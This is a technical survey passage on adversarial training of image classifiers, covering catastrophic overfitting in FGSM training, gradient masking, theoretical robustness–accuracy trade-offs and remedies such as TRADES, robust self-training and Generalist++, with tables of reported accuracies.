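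The form of the random start affects how robust the network becomes. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with their own random-start attack, and it scored over 90% under that attack but 18.0% under 20-step PGD. Wong and colleagues repeated this training with ten random seeds and got an average accuracy of 34.6% under PGD, with a standard deviation of 36 points. When they drew the start uniformly from the whole budget and used a full-sized step, the average rose to 86.2% and the standard deviation fell to under one point.

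#### What happens during the collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training perturbation and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.82 to 0.00. That similarity began to decline 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, too late to show up in measurements made once per epoch.

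Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which changes more slowly than the weights themselves and stayed robust through the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the accuracy under PGD. Training could therefore drift from a robust network to a masked one without a rise in the loss to push it back.

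This fits an observation Goodfellow and colleagues made when they introduced FGSM training. The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent treats each perturbation as fixed and does not account for how changing the weights will alter the next one. No part of the weight update is computed to weaken the attack. If the training loss is nearly the same with and without gradient masking, small random movements of the weights may be enough to produce masking.

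Other recent studies describe different signs of this collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some FGSM perturbations lower the loss during training when they should raise it, and that a few of these appear before the collapse. The 2017 account of label leaking had described the same reversal. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsing network loses almost all the features it had used for more than one class. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the training perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern to which a network has learned a fixed response. This is close to the original explanation of label leaking, in which the network recognises the attack's pattern.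 These accounts are compatible and differ mainly in what they measure.

#### Remedies

*SORA* (2026) groups the proposed remedies by strategy. Some add randomness to the training perturbations, as Wong and colleagues did, and some adapt the step size to the course of training or to the individual image. In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead proposed gradient alignment, a penalty meant to keep the gradient pointing in a similar direction across the perturbation budget. If the direction stays similar, a single step approximates the worst case better.

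Pan compares many of these methods on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, using AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. The figures are means and standard deviations over several training runs.

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% |
| FGSM with larger random noise and no clipping | 47.77 ± 0.41% |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 47.99 ± 0.62% |
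| Pan's method | 50.45 ± 0.20% |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the experiment keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which comes from before the collapse. The wide spread in results for the random start suggests that it is a less reliable remedy than the 2020 results implied.

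Pan's method adds two penalties that keep the outputs for clean and perturbed images close together. It also resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best value. The method matches the best multi-step result in the table at roughly half the training time of PGD. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, while none of the four runs with it did. Pan acknowledges that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The reset also does not fix plain FGSM training, where the running average also drifts eventually.

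Claims to have eliminated the collapse need testing on more than one dataset. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* proposes a penalty on perturbations that lower the loss and reports that the penalty removes catastrophic overfitting. In Pan's comparison, a version of that method scored 47.38% on CIFAR-10 but 8.74% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs. The standard deviation on Tiny-ImageNet was 11.65 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed.

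### The early success on MNIST

Against this record, the early success of Goodfellow and colleagues on MNIST looks surprising, because FGSM training reduced both the error under FGSM (to 17.9%) and the clean error (to 0.84%). The clean result came from a network with 240 units per layer, but the FGSM result seems to come from an enlarged network with 1,600 units per layer. The researchers chose the larger network's length of training by the error on perturbed validation digits. Its clean error was 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.78% over five runs with it.

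The adversarially trained MNIST network shows faint signs of gradient masking. Its error was 19.6% on digits perturbed for the original network and 17.9% on digits perturbed with its own gradient. This gap of 1.7 points is small compared with 10 points for Inception v3 and 41 points for the wide CIFAR-10 network. Kurakin and colleagues later re-examined the MNIST classifier and found that it leaked labels too, though on at most 79 of 10,000 test digits. For most perturbation budgets, FGSM still caused more errors than the classifier made on clean digits, so it still worked as an attack.

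The experiment predates BIM by two years, so how well the network resisted stronger attacks is unknown. In later MNIST runs, robustness to PGD ranged from almost none to a great deal, which shows that success against a one-step attack is not enough to establish robustness to stronger ones.

### Masking and the 2017 comparison

The adversarially trained 2017 network of Strauss and colleagues gained accuracy under BIM but not under FGSM, the reverse of the usual pattern of masking. Its FGSM score of 17.78% is hard to reconcile with either solution of the training objective. Both the robust solution and the degenerate one have low loss on FGSM images, so a network near either should do well under FGSM at the budget used in training. The two FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues scored above 90%. Even the network that Wong and colleagues rescued by stopping early scored 38.86%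 at a similar budget, under a much stronger attack than FGSM. The network of Strauss and colleagues had probably not come close to either solution at the test budget of 0.03.

Training with too small an ε therefore remains at least as plausible an explanation as masking. This is an inference, but two findings support it. Kurakin and colleagues observed that networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that ε, so they drew a new value at random for each training image. Mądry and colleagues found that at small budgets FGSM is close to PGD, and training on it can give a network real resistance to small changes. That resistance would help more under BIM's smaller test budget than under FGSM's.

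Masking at a small training budget could produce a similar pattern. BIM starts at the clean image, and each of its eight steps on CIFAR-10 moved a pixel by only 0.0025. If the loss surface was bent close to the image, the first few gradients may have pointed the wrong way and wasted much of the attack. Pan saw a short attack stall in a collapsed network, which kept 86% accuracy under three-step PGD but not under ten-step PGD, which defeated it. FGSM would have stepped over the bent region, but in a misleading direction. It nevertheless caused exactly as many errors as it did in an undefended network, so masking is a less likely explanation than plain training at too small a budget.

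Two further attacks on the same network would help decide between these explanations. If the network's gradient was masked, perturbations computed on an undefended network should do more damage than those from its own gradient at the same budget, and running BIM for more steps should reduce its 31% accuracy sharply. If the network was instead trained at too small a budget, perturbations from its own gradient should still do more damage, and the extra BIM steps should reduce accuracy less.

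## Why a robust classifier may have to give up useful features

One-step adversarial training fails when FGSM poorly approximates the worst perturbation. Training against the actual worst perturbation avoids that problem, but it can still reduce clean accuracy. Some features of an image help predict its class, but an attacker can reverse them without exceeding the perturbation budget. A classifier that uses these features makes fewer errors on clean images but is easier to fool.

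### One strong feature and many faint ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, made this argument exact with an artificial problem that has two classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

xᵢ = ηy + noise, for each of the other d features

The noise in each feature is independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The first feature is strong because an attacker must move it by more than 1 to change its sign. The others are weak because their signal η is much smaller than the noise.

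With p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, the sign of one faint feature matches the label only 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 leaves the signal at 0.1 but shrinks the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1/√900, or 0.033. The signal is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

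An attacker who can move every feature by up to 2η = 0.2 can subtract 0.2y from each faint feature, which changes its mean from 0.1y to −0.1y. The mean of their average is then three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong feature shrinks in magnitude from 1 to 0.8 at worst, so its sign doesn't change and it still gives 95% accuracy.

The most accurate classifier on clean inputs uses both the sign of the strong feature and the sum of the faint ones, weighting each by how informative it is about the label. The table gives the robust accuracy of all three classifiers at several attack budgets. The figures are exact because the strongest attack on each classifier moves every faint feature against the label by the full budget.

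| Classifier | Clean | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the faint features | 99.87% | 93.32% | 50.00% | 0.13% |
| Best combination for clean inputs | 99.95% | 97.01% | 66.94% | 0.58% |
| Strong feature alone | 95.00% | 95.00% | 95.00% | 95.00% |

At a budget of 0.05, combining the faint features with the strong one is still more robust than using the strong one alone, so faint features are worth using when the budget is well below η. At a budget of 0.2, adding them reduces robustness.

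### A bound for every classifier

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this conflict on their distribution. If the budget is at least 2η, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

robust accuracy ≤ (p / (1 − p))·δ

For p = 0.95, the factor p / (1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

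The proof compares inputs on which the strong feature and the faint features agree with inputs on which they conflict. On clean data, the faint features always come from the distribution for the true label, and the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time. Conflicts therefore make up 5% of clean inputs, and the faint features are right in all of them. An attacker who subtracts 2ηy from every faint feature gives these features exactly the distribution for the opposite label. Conflicts then make up 95% of inputs, and the strong feature is right in all of them. These conflicts have the same distribution as the natural ones, so no classifier can tell them apart.

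Let A be a classifier's error rate on clean inputs where the features agree, and B its error rate on clean conflicts. Then

clean error = pA + (1 − p)B

accuracy under this attack = (1 − p)A + pB

The second line contains error rates because an answer that is wrong for a natural input is right for the attacked input that looks the same. A classifier with a clean error of 1% can misclassify at most a fifth of the natural conflicts, since conflicts make up 5% of natural inputs. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the conflicts under attack. These make up 95% of attacked inputs, so the bound is 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

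The proof holds for any classifier, regardless of how it works or how much data it was trained on. An ensemble that averages the probabilities of many networks still assigns one label to each input, so the bound applies to it too. The attack in the proof uses neither gradients nor knowledge of the weights, and the same shift works against every member at once. If averaging raises clean accuracy above 95% on this distribution, the upper limit on robust accuracy falls. Real images may not follow such a distribution, so only converged attacks on real ensembles can show how far this reasoning applies to them.

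A second theorem covers the training of a linear support vector machine, a classifier that takes the sign of a weighted sum of the features. It assumes a slightly stronger signal (η at least 4/√d) and p at most 0.975. Ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy at a budget of 2η. Adversarial training sets the weight of every faint feature to zero, which leaves both accuracies at p. Each unit of weight on a faint feature adds η to the score of the correct class on average, but allows the attacker to subtract ε, so if ε is larger than η, the weight lowers the average score under attack.

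Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in a linear classifier that separates the digits 5 and 7 in MNIST. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels with very little correlation with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. They then trained ordinary classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels and found that adding less correlated ones raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

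### Exact results for Gaussian data

The conflict does not depend on having one feature with only two values. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, uses a formula from earlier work for two classes whose features all follow normal distributions. The classes have means +μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary, separately and together. The budget here limits the overall (Euclidean) length of the perturbation instead of the change to each feature. Of all possible classifiers, the one with the highest robust accuracy takes the sign of w·x, where

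w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

Here I is the identity matrix, and τ is zero when there is no attack and grows with the attack budget. If the features are independent, feature i has weight μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ), where λᵢ is its variance. When τ = 0, a feature with a small mean can have a large weight if its variance is even smaller. As τ grows, differences in variance affect the weights less, and the weights become nearly proportional to the means.

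Two features are enough to show the effect, one with mean 1 and variance 1 and the other with mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The best clean classifier gives the second feature 20 times the weight of the first and is 98.7% accurate, but a perturbation of length 0.54 cuts its accuracy to 0.5%. The best robust classifier for perturbations of that length has τ = 1 and weights of 0.50 and 0.20. Its robust accuracy is 69.2%, but its clean accuracy is only 86.0%.

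If all the directions that carry signal in a Gaussian problem have equal variance, adding τ rescales their weights by the same factor, so predictions and clean accuracy stay the same. If the variances differ, Kumano proves that adversarial training of linear transformers (a simplified form of the networks used in language models) loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data. In Kumano's experiments with ordinary transformers on pairs of image classes, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% on Tiny ImageNet and from 78.0% to 74.6% on Caltech-256. The drop on Caltech-256 is smaller than the standard deviation across training runs.

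Other exact results show which properties of the data matter. In 2020, Javanmard and colleagues worked out the trade-off for linear models and limits on what any algorithm can achieve (Qian and Xing, 2025, *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*). *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reviews later work on Gaussian classes, including a 2023 proof that unequal class sizes can prevent one classifier from minimising both clean and robust error. One reason is that the best decision boundary lies closer to the rarer class, and an attack moves it further in that direction by effectively bringing the class means closer together. By contrast, Javanmard and Mehrabi showed in 2024 that a classifier can be nearly optimal on both measures if a small number of hidden variables generates the data.

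### Boundary error and the TRADES loss

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

A classifier's predicted class changes at its decision boundary. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of this boundary, close enough for an attacker to push them across.

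Reducing either clean error or boundary error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary, so its clean error and robust error are both 50%.

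In the wide CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, PGD training raised clean error by about 8 points compared with ordinary training and reduced boundary error, measured with 20-step PGD, by about 50 points.

Zhang and colleagues turned the two-part formula into a training method called TRADES, which minimises the average of

J(f(x), y) + (1/λ)·max J(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f(x) is the network's output for image x, and J is the cross-entropy loss. The first term compares the output for the clean image with the true label. The second term compares the outputs for the clean and perturbed images, where δ is chosen to make these outputs differ as much as possible within the budget. Minimizing this term pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. It does not use the label, unlike the second term of Goodfellow and colleagues' loss.

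The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms. Zhang and colleagues varied it for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031 and measured accuracy under 20-step PGD. Clean accuracy minus accuracy under PGD is a lower bound on boundary error.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Measured boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
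| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 51.85% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

As the weight rises, each additional point of robustness requires giving up more clean accuracy. Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised accuracy under PGD by 18.2 points. Increasing it from 3 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raised accuracy under PGD by only 1.0. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point and raised accuracy under PGD by 4.6 points.

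The training method also shifts this trade-off curve. On a larger network, TRADES with a weight of 1 scored 88.64% on clean images and 49.14% under PGD, and with a weight of 6 it scored 84.92% and 56.61%. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 87.30% and 47.04% under the same attack settings. TRADES with a weight of 1 did better on both measures, so some of the clean accuracy lost with the earlier method was avoidable.

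Mixing clean images into the training data also changes a network's balance between clean accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues compared PGD training on CIFAR-10 with and without an equal share of clean images. Their undefended network had a clean accuracy of 92.20%. They measured accuracy under attack with the same attack budget as in training.

| Training budget | Clean, PGD images only | Clean, half clean images | Under attack, PGD images only | Under attack, half clean images |
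|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 90.13% | 69.92% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 88.27% | 57.79% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 84.72% | 41.93% | 37.56% |

In the 2017 comparison, equal weighting lowered the clean accuracy of Strauss and colleagues' network by 2.7 points. In the table, equal mixing lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points at 2/255, 3.9 points at 4/255 and 7.5 points at 8/255, which is close to the 2017 test budget. The small loss in 2017 is therefore another sign that the training budget was small, but a weak one, because the networks differed and Strauss and colleagues trained on one-step perturbations.

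### The objection from separated classes

In both artificial problems above, inputs from different classes can lie very close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images from different classes do not lie this close. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, which is also how the budget is usually measured, and searched for the closest pairs with different labels.

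| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. In every row, the closest two images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, so an attacker cannot make any two such images identical by moving each by up to ε. This holds for MNIST even at ε = 0.3.

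If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust up to r. Yang and colleagues construct one by assigning each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. A perturbation smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so its label does not change. For CIFAR-10, the measured separation would make r equal to 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

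They point out that the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet this condition, because normally distributed noise is unbounded and the strong feature sometimes disagrees with the label. The bound also requires a perturbation budget of at least 2η, while the budgets usually used for images are small compared with the distances between classes.

However, separation in a dataset is weaker evidence than it appears. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the artificial problem with 900 faint features, the closest pair with different labels would typically differ by about 3 in at least one feature, because 900 noisy values almost never all match. That is 15 times the budget of 0.2, whereas the separation in CIFAR-10 is about 7 times its budget. Yet no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new inputs from the artificial problem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured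 only the available images, not every image the classes could contain. They argue that any closer pairs must be rare because none appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness should be possible on those sets.

### Existence and training

Even if such a classifier exists for CIFAR-10, training may not find it. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every image that a class could contain, but the training set has only 50,000 examples. The training image nearest to a new photograph of a cat may be a truck.

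Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled about 93% of training images under ten-step PGD, but only 43.5% of test images. Training had therefore found weights that were both accurate and fairly robust on the training images, and most of the failures were on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and stresses the amount of training data. Computation may be another obstacle. Yang and colleagues cite a constructed problem in which finding a classifier that is both accurate and robust takes far more computation than finding one that is only accurate.

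*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the most robust classifier with the most accurate one when any decision boundary is allowed. It proves that, under certain conditions on the data, the two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart if the accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart if it has corners, where ε is the perturbation budget. At small budgets, robustness therefore requires only a small shift of the boundary. The theorem does not limit the error rate, however, and a small shift could still change the predicted labels of many images if they lie close to the boundary.

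Restricting the shape of the boundary can make the conflict much worse. Morris and colleagues cite a problem constructed by Nakkiran in which every linear classifier satisfies

robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1, for some γ > 0

As clean error approaches zero, robust error must approach 100%. Nakkiran attributes the conflict to the simplicity of the classifiers rather than to robustness itself. Morris and colleagues describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as another result about linear classifiers, but its proof covers every classifier. The theorem is still compatible with the limit on the boundary shift, because the theorem's bound applies only when the budget is at least 2η, and the limit is informative mainly when ε is small.

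With a finite training set, Morris and colleagues can guarantee a small shift only if the number of examples is at least on the order of (1/ε)^(Cd), where d is the number of input values and C is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input values and a budget ε of 0.03, even C = 1.5 requires a number of examples about 7,000 digits long. Real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so far fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not prove this.

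Tsipras and colleagues had already allowed that a perfect classifier might exist. Even if one does, current networks might owe part of their accuracy to features that an attacker can reverse. Adversarial training would then lower clean accuracy by removing those features, unless the network also learned robust features that were just as informative.

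## How data, network size and training method change the loss of clean accuracy

An adversarially trained network gives up fragile features. Whether it learns robust features that are as informative depends on its training data, its size and the training method. Improvements in all three have recovered much of the clean accuracy that early adversarially trained networks lost on CIFAR-10.

### Robust learning needs more examples

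Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the number of training examples that accuracy and robustness require. Their artificial problem has d features and two equally common classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1:

x = yθ* + noise

The learner has to estimate θ*, a vector of d numbers with Euclidean length √d, so a typical entry is about 1 in size. The noise in each feature is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation σ of at most a constant times d^(1/4). A classifier that knew θ* could be both accurate and robust by taking the sign of θ*·x, so only a shortage of data prevents the learner from achieving both. The problem of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, forces a choice between accuracy and robustness.

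A single example is enough for clean accuracy. If the learner multiplies one training input by its label and uses the result as its weights, the clean error is at most 1% with high probability. Robustness takes more. For a budget ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, averaging n such products gives a robust error of at most 1%, again with high probability, if

n ≥ c₁ε²√d

Schmidt and colleagues also proved a limit for every learning algorithm. With noise of the order of d^(1/4), the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, hardly better than always giving the same answer, if

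n ≤ c₂ε²√d / log d

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. At a fixed budget, the number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, every entry of θ* is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Weights from one example are mostly noise. On clean inputs, the errors in the weights largely cancel out across the features, and the classifier is more than 99.9% accurate. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.25 moves each one against the sign of its weight, so the errors add up and robust accuracy is only about 47%. Averaging two examples raises robust accuracy to about 92%, and averaging four raises it above 99.9%.

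The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that take only the values +1 and −1. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounded every feature to +1 or −1 did not, because rounding removes small perturbations. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, and adding a rounding step greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robust training. This may partly explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy so little on MNIST, where Goodfellow and colleagues even saw a small gain.

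The theorems concern robust accuracy and do not explain why clean accuracy should fall. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how more data affects both kinds of accuracy. They adversarially trained a vision transformer with a budget of 8/255. This type of network splits an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. The training data mixed real CIFAR-10 images with images from a set of 50 million generated by a diffusion model.

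| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Both accuracies rose by about 17 points between the first row and the fourth, with the same network and number of epochs. Vision transformers need a lot of data even in ordinary training, so part of the gain in clean accuracy is probably unrelated to attacks.

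### How correctly labelled examples can do harm

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that training on perturbed images with correct labels can raise the error on clean inputs, although these images seem only to add information. This can happen even when the learner could represent a perfect predictor.

Their simplest case is a linear regression with three features, in which the true target is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃. The training set starts with one input, (0, 0, 1). Many sets of weights fit it exactly, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. This gives the correct third weight and sets the other two to zero. Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, θ₁ + θ₂, determines the sum of the first two weights but not how to divide it. The learner splits it equally, because that gives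 the smallest sum of squares.

If θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, the learner's first two weights change from 0 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to the truth and the second is further from it. If the features are uncorrelated and have average squares λ₁ and λ₂, the mean squared error on new inputs changes from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, it rises from 1 to 2.75. For any positive θ₁ and θ₂, the extra example does harm when

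λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂)

The harm comes from too few examples. Another correct example, such as (1, 0, 0), would determine both weights and remove the error. Raghunathan and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the labelled training set grew. They suggest that the gap could disappear with unlimited data. They also cite a proof by Min and colleagues that the trade-off persists with any amount of data when perturbations are large enough to change the true target.

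Robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019, can reduce the loss of clean accuracy by using unlabelled images. An ordinary network first learns from the labelled images and then labels the unlabelled ones. A second network trains adversarially on both sets and also learns to match the first network's predictions on the unperturbed unlabelled images.

In the regression example, unlabelled inputs would show that the second feature varies more than the first, so an error in its weight adds more to the loss. The learner should choose the weights that fit the extra example and keep predictions on the unlabelled inputs closest to the original ones. With the numbers above, this gives 0.91 and 0.09 instead of the equal split, and the error falls to 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, robust self-training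 never has a higher clean error than ordinary training, and its robust error equals its clean error.

They then tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, a budget of 8/255 and a 20-step attack.

| Training | Clean, labelled data only | Clean, with unlabelled images | Under attack, labelled data only | Under attack, with unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
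| PGD | 87.3% | 91.8% | 45.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 63.1% |

Ordinary training also gained from the unlabelled images, so a fair comparison between training methods uses figures from the same column. The extra images reduced the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and PGD training from 7.9 to 4.6 points, and the gap between ordinary and TRADES training from 11.2 to 6.7 points, a reduction of about two-fifths in each case.

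### Network size

An adversarially trained network has to give the same label to every image within the budget around a training image. This usually takes a more intricate decision boundary than separating the training images alone. A network too small to represent that boundary can protect some images only by misclassifying others. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 13 points for a narrow network and 8 points for a wide one.

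More recent networks follow the same pattern. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained two architectures with PGD on CIFAR-10 without extra data. The smaller, ResNet-18, was 82.92% accurate on clean images and 46.74% under AutoAttack. The larger, WideResNet-28-10, scored more than four points higher on both measures, at 87.49% and 50.96%. Size made less difference on Tiny ImageNet, where clean accuracy rose only from 46.32% to 47.79%.

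Wide networks are limited more by training data than by size. Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set completely, even under attack, but was only 47% accurate on attacked test images. A larger network cannot fix that without more data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that the most robust earlier network, with 267 million weights, was too large for the computation spent on training it. They used the same computation to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and it was about one percentage point more accurate under AutoAttack.

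### Margins wider than the budget requires

Moving the decision boundary further than ε from an image adds no robustness at that budget, but it can cause images of another class that lie in the extra margin to be misclassified. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training pushes the boundary too far in certain adversarial directions, which reduces clean accuracy. Their remedy, helper-based adversarial training, counteracts this by adding examples with deliberately wrong labels. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports excessive margins, but describes them as only a partial cause of the trade-off.

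Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that helper-based training gives a notable gain in clean accuracy without a loss of robustness. In figures that Wang, Ye and colleagues collected for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the helper-based network was more accurate than their own PGD-trained network on clean images (59.19% against 56.56%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (23.75% against 25.02%). The two networks had different training set-ups, so the difference of about one point in robustness may not be due to the method.

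Wang, Ye and colleagues studied the training images closest to the decision boundary, defined as those that the network labels correctly but that an attack can make it mislabel with less than a tenth of the perturbation budget. Reducing the training perturbations for these images to a tenth of the budget or to zero hardly changed robustness, and a suitable choice of perturbation raised clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations for all the other images made the network much less robust. Standard adversarial training therefore loses some clean accuracy by using perturbations that add almost no robustness.

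The method uses weaker perturbations for images near the decision boundary and adds a penalty. To compute the penalty, it makes two versions of each training image with ordinary changes such as cropping, attacks both, and blends the attacked versions in some proportion. The penalty is low when the network's prediction for the blended image matches its predictions for the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportion. This encourages the network's output to change gradually between nearby images.

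On CIFAR-10, the method raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. For WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy barely changed, from 87.49% to 87.54%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.96% to 51.76%. The method recovers little of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

### Conflicting gradients

Training on clean and perturbed images together can also produce conflicting gradients within each update. If increasing a weight lowers the clean loss but raises the adversarial loss, the two gradients have opposite signs at that weight and partly cancel when added. If this happens at most weights, an update that improves one kind of accuracy tends to reduce the other.

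Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, avoid adding the gradients by training two copies of a network, one on clean images and one on PGD images, each with its own learning rate. A third set of weights follows a running average of the two:

θ ← 0.999·θ + 0.001·(γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two copies, and γ sets the balance between them. After 75 of the 120 epochs, the averaged weights are copied back into both networks at regular intervals to keep them from drifting too far apart. The result is a single network of the original size.

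The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, without extra data.

| Training method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-32-10, clean | WideResNet-32-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD images only | 84.32% | 44.37% | 87.32% | 46.11% |
| Clean and PGD losses, equally weighted | 87.34% | 40.06% | 89.27% | 44.81% |
| Generalist++ | 89.09% | 46.07% | 91.03% | 52.91% |

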